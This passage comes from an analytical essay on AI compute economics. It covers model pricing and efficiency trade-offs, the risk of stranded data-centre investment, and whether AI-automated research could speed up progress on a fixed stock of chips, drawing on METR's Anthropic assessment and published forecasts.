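The last option turns a training saving into an inference saving. Halving the parameters and doubling the training text leaves training compute about the same, but each token the finished model generates takes about half the computation. A smaller model trained this way would normally be somewhat weaker, but the better method makes up the difference. The lab can use the saving to lower prices, serve more users with the same chips, or let the model reason for longer.

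Dario Amodei argued in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek that companies put savings from efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models, because more intelligent systems are so valuable. The evidence since then is more mixed. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so neither company is using better methods to reduce its total spending. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Much of Anthropic's extra computing must therefore have gone to experiments, synthetic data, serving customers, and larger models that were either unreleased or exceptions to this pattern.

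The companies' product ranges show several of these choices. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol for $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 and $1.20 after an 80% price cut in July 2026 (Tunguz, 2026, *There's not enough AI*). A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 would cost 65 cents with Sol and under 3 cents with Luna. Anthropic's range runs from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to the large Fable models.

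Google has competed on cost among the more capable models. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Price per task is a more useful comparison here than price per token, since a model with cheap tokens may use many of them.

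A wide range of models lets a lab charge more to customers who need the best one without losing those who don't. But the higher price can be hard to justify. In August, Tunguz compared GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3 with the more expensive Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on an Artificial Analysis index. The cheaper pair averaged 58 points and the expensive pair 60.5. *State of AI* still finds heavy use of expensive models, which suggests that many customers will pay for a small advantage on important work.

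The number of chips the industry needs also depends on which models customers choose. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. No one knows whether there will be work for that many agents.

### Secrecy, frequent releases and chips bought ahead

A lab that publishes a good method gives its rivals the same efficiency gain. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and finds a method with a 2× efficiency gain. The leader's advantage in effective compute is then 20× until the follower learns the method, when it returns to 10×. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13× a year, the larger cluster gives the leader a lead of about eleven months, and keeping the method secret adds about three.

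The example shows why a lab would guard its methods and still want more chips. Rivals can copy a method from a paper, a former employee or an open-weight model's code, but they can't get a cluster that way. Chips alone are not enough either, as the lag of Amazon's open-weight model Ergo suggests. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that training at large scale is a hard engineering problem that takes talented researchers.

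Secrecy also has disadvantages for the lab. Outside researchers can't test or improve a method they don't know about, and a company that publishes nothing may find it harder to hire researchers who want recognition. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe many of their methods in detail, perhaps because labs that are behind have less of a lead to protect and more to gain from attention.

Falling prices also push labs to release models often. If the price of a new level of performance drops 66% a quarter, a lab can charge only about 12% of a model's launch price after six months. Customers also switch easily. Kharazian says a new model can shift billions of dollars of business spending from one provider to another within a month. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Every release lets rivals collect the model's answers for distillation, but a lab that holds a model back loses sales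 during the months when the model is worth most.

Adding computing power takes much longer than adopting a new method. A large data centre takes a year or two to build, and its owner must reserve chips, memory and electricity in advance. A lab that discovers a valuable method in 2027 will have to use it on chips ordered in 2025 or 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still not have enough capacity, according to Tunguz.

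Nvidia has to plan ahead in the same way. The purchases it has committed to make from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). With a gross margin of about 75%, the goods Nvidia sold in the third quarter cost it roughly $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of sales. If sales keep growing 20% a quarter, the commitments would cover less than two years. Nvidia evidently expects something closer to 20% growth than to flat sales.

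### Could the clusters end up stranded?

Phillips reports that the largest American cloud companies are on track to spend $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that Goldman Sachs forecasts another $1.1 trillion in 2027. If customers can do most of their work with cheap models, these investments may be stranded, meaning that revenue from them never covers their cost.

Lower prices are usually expected to lead to more use. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, accepts that use is soaring: Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago. But he argues that prices have fallen almost as fast, so cheaper inference does not by itself increase revenue. If the price elasticity of demand is near one, every chip can be in use and investors may still earn no return.

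*Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) gives mixed evidence. Businesses in Ramp's data used 11.1 times as many tokens but spent only 4.7 times as much, while Anthropic's sales grew 13.6-fold, according to its prospectus. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and Anthropic's growth may partly reflect business taken from competitors.

Phillips concludes from rising chip rents and falling token prices that AI companies' costs already exceed what they can charge, by a growing margin. These trends don't establish that. A chip that produces three times as many tokens an hour can rent for more while each token costs less to produce. The shift to small models lowers the average token price, but those models are also cheaper to run. To know whether AI companies lose money on each answer, we would need their costs per answer, which they don't publish.

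Whether a cluster pays for itself depends more directly on the rent it earns. At the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, the capital cost is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Spread over five years, that is $1.14 an hour if the chip is always busy and $2.28 if it is busy half the time, excluding electricity, staff and interest. Rents rose in 2026, which suggests that owners were not yet facing a glut. A sudden tenfold efficiency gain could still hurt them, because customers may need years to find ten times as much work, and owners have only five years to recover their capital.

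If better methods cut the compute needed per task by a factor of three each year and the stock of computing power grows 3.3× a year, the amount of work must grow about tenfold a year to keep the chips equally busy. Labs can use some of the spare capacity for a while by running more experiments or training larger models, but they still need revenue or investors to pay for it.

The loss would fall more heavily on labs than on the cloud companies that rent them chips. A cloud company with a long contract is safe as long as the lab can pay, but the lab has a fixed bill and customers who can leave within a month. While chips are scarce, a lab that loses customers can probably pass its capacity on to a rival. That would become much harder if demand slowed across the industry.

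## Could AI-run research advance without more chips?

AI agents already do part of the research at leading labs. If they find better methods, labs can train stronger models on the same chips, and those models may find still better methods. Progress could then speed up even if nobody bought another chip. The main objection is that researchers have to test new methods in training runs, which also need chips.

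### How the feedback loop would work

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Whether one happens depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder.

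Suppose a lab with a fixed stock of chips takes twelve months to double the efficiency of its methods, and every further doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, the next one takes 16 months and the one after that 21, so progress slows. If each doubling makes research three times as fast, the next one takes 8 months and the one after that a little over 5. If this pattern continued, the lab would complete infinitely many doublings within three years, but in practice it would run out of something it needed first.

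Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. A lab could hand all its research to AI and still not achieve this.

### Research uses most of the research compute

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, which here means all training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

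A lab whose yearly research compute equals ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP would have enough left after one final run for 900 experiments of 10^24 FLOP, or 90,000 of 10^22. If agents proposed a thousand times as many ideas, the lab still couldn't run more tests of either size. It could run smaller tests, but the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale.

If the stock of chips is fixed, running agents also leaves fewer chips for the experiments that test their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it may no longer be small.

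Progress may need less experimentation than the 90% figure suggests. Labs had plenty of chips and few researchers in 2024, so they may have run tests that a careful researcher with less compute would have skipped. Half of the pretraining innovations in Barnett's catalogue also appear to have needed no more than eight H100s.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, σ is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of researchers to compute when researchers become 1% cheaper relative to compute. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers add little without more compute, just as a tenth cook adds little to a restaurant with one oven. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a lab can make up for missing compute with more or better thinking.

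A common formula for research output R is

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour, human or AI, and E is experimental compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(L·E). The table shows what happens if labour grows while experimental compute stays the same:

| σ | Output with 10× the labour | Output with 1,000× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
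| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could not do more than double the output.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how leading labs changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative prices of the two changed. They fitted two versions of their model. In the basic version, which counts all experimental compute, researchers and compute are substitutes. The other version accounts for the growth of frontier AI models, which means that an experiment of a relevant size needs more and more compute. In that version, researchers and compute are complements.

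Both results can fit the same history because labs now have vastly more FLOP per researcher, but not vastly more frontier-sized experiments per researcher. The answer depends on how large an experiment has to be before researchers can learn anything useful from it about a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A lab could find out more directly by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little, the two are complements.

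The agents may also run out of good ideas before they run out of chips. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that each 1% speedup cost about $2,500 in human labour. An agent's first improvements cost far less, even including the cost of its experiments, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's result comes from a single run on a program that people had already optimised heavily, and stronger models released since then may level off at a different point.

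### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to a product of three numbers. A self-sustaining acceleration needs

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by one, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

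To see how close the loop is to that threshold, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less and which Anthropic released when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude sped up their work by about 4×, which works out to 4^(1/16), or about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This means the loop amplifies progress but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

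The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a faster engineer speeds up only the part of research that depends on engineers. But the figure is an average over sixteen points, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, instead of 3×, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Research effort has probably grown faster too, now that labs run so many agents, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation helps organise the question, but it doesn't show whether the labs are above or below the threshold.

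Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that part comes to need 1% of the compute it used before, the total falls to 50.5% of its original level, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Further work on the same part gains almost nothing. Some improvements also have a built-in limit. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast on that chip.

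AI is likely to help most where a program can check the result, as in making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up in a few abilities, such as coding and mathematics, than across many. They also model a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips. That loop is clearly running already, but it depends on a growing stock of chips.

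### What a tenfold better method is worth on the same chips

The usual model multiplies the quality of methods, A, by training compute, T, to get capability:

C = A·T

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme case in which better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T)·T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose methods and compute both start at 1, so capability is 1 in both models, and AI researchers then make methods ten times better.

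| Training compute | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new chips) | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

Without new chips, the tenfold improvement gives ten times the capability in the usual model and no gain in the other. There, the improvement takes full effect once compute has also grown tenfold, but a software-only acceleration would stall in the meantime.

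Real methods lie somewhere between these extremes, since some past improvements saved about the same share of compute at every scale. Past methods may also have favoured large runs only because researchers expected runs to keep growing and looked for methods to suit them. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers and AI agents would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do.

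Without more chips, however, AI researchers could not run the larger tests that make good methods easier to spot. Forethought points out that with 2026-sized training runs, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin. With a fixed computing budget, progress depends more on choosing the right small experiments and interpreting them correctly.

### Are models good at choosing experiments?

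Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which they call experimental research taste, in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended tasks that resemble AI research at leading labs and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The model being tested designs an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it, and the model interprets the result and designs the next one. By their measure, a researcher who needs half as much experimental compute as an expert to reach the same score has twice the expert's taste.

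Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). In the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The result bears directly on the bottleneck argument. If a shortage of experiments limits research, extra programmers or agents help little, but a researcher who learns 2.3 times as much from each unit of compute relieves the shortage as well as 2.3 times the chips would. A doubling every three months is 16× a year. Even a doubling every five months, the upper end of the 95% interval, would be about 5× a year, faster than the world's stock of AI chips is growing.

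That pace can't last, because some experiments will always be necessary, however good a model's taste. The models' final scores on the tasks show no similar break in trend, so the recent gain is mostly in reaching a good result with fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also give each model its research problem, so the benchmark doesn't test the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which may be the harder part of a lab's work.

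Other evidence also suggests that AI is becoming more helpful in research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its own researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But code is only an input to research, so discoveries need not have increased fourfold as well.

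### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR looked for the effect on finished models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts free tokens from the labs but no payment.

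METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but says it is quite unsure of that.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

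The public models' scores alone could also reflect a single jump in spring 2026, with Mythos Preview, rather than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether research could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to keep other developers from benefiting.

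A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. If chips keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth of effective compute. She estimates 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.
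2. Methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, doubling research output with the same experiments takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She ends up at roughly 10×.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×, which is close to the 10× figure. But that figure assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. An older estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight in research is also a third, the range in the second step rises from 4×–9× to 8×–27×. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could triple research output. So if METR is right about AI's role, either researchers and compute are weaker complements than this σ implies,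 or the agents also get more out of each experiment, as TasteVal suggests.

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate progress without new chips. In natural logarithms, training compute has historically added 1.46 a year to effective compute, and methods have added 1.10. Doubling the total of 2.56 through methods alone would raise their contribution to 3.66. If the lab's training compute then stopped growing, progress would at first be about 1.4 times as fast as the old trend. That would last only as long as the agents kept finding methods at the new rate with a fixed budget for experiments, which nobody has observed. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4× a year throughout the period METR studied.

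### Or did large-scale RL simply arrive late?

If nostalgebraist is right, large-scale RL sped up Anthropic's progress just as it had sped up OpenAI's a year earlier. On this account, the industry's faster trend since 2024 reflected OpenAI's progress, because its models held most of the records at the time. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents were still too weak. The frontier is not moving at four times its original rate, as it would be if reasoning had doubled its pace in 2024 and AI-run research had doubled it again in 2025.

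The 2024 break itself seems real, because Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One of those ways keeps more frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress.

METR partly agrees with the objection, since it accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for that claim. RL also can't explain why the loss of Anthropic's unreleased models is falling faster, though that trend covers only three months. Most likely, RL started the speed-up and AI help now accounts for part of it. The public evidence fits an even split as well as it fits METR's 80%.

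Whether the speed-up could continue without more chips depends on which explanation is right. Labs scale up RL mostly by using more compute, so a speed-up from RL is largely a gain from computing power and should fade once RL takes up a large part of a lab's compute. A speed-up from AI research could continue on the same chips, at least until the number of experiments they could run became the limit.

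### Forecasts and what they assume about chips

Forecasts have become bolder over the past year. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

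METR's Anthropic report in November led to much shorter timelines. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Later in November, in the essay introducing OpenAI's loss series, Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

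| Forecast | What would happen | Role of chips |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | More chips would count as much as better methods |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028 | Concerns ability, whatever the number of chips |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, by naive extrapolation | Compute keeps growing at about its old rate |
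| Todd, November 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 | Extends a trend from years of fast growth in compute |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Possibly an avalanche of pretraining advances in 2027 | Comes from a company that plans a large expansion in 2027 |

None of these forecasts holds the number of chips fixed, so all of them could come true without showing that AI-run research can advance without more chips. Automation could also arrive on time but speed up research less than expected. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well they can divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results. More chips would add researchers without removing that limit.
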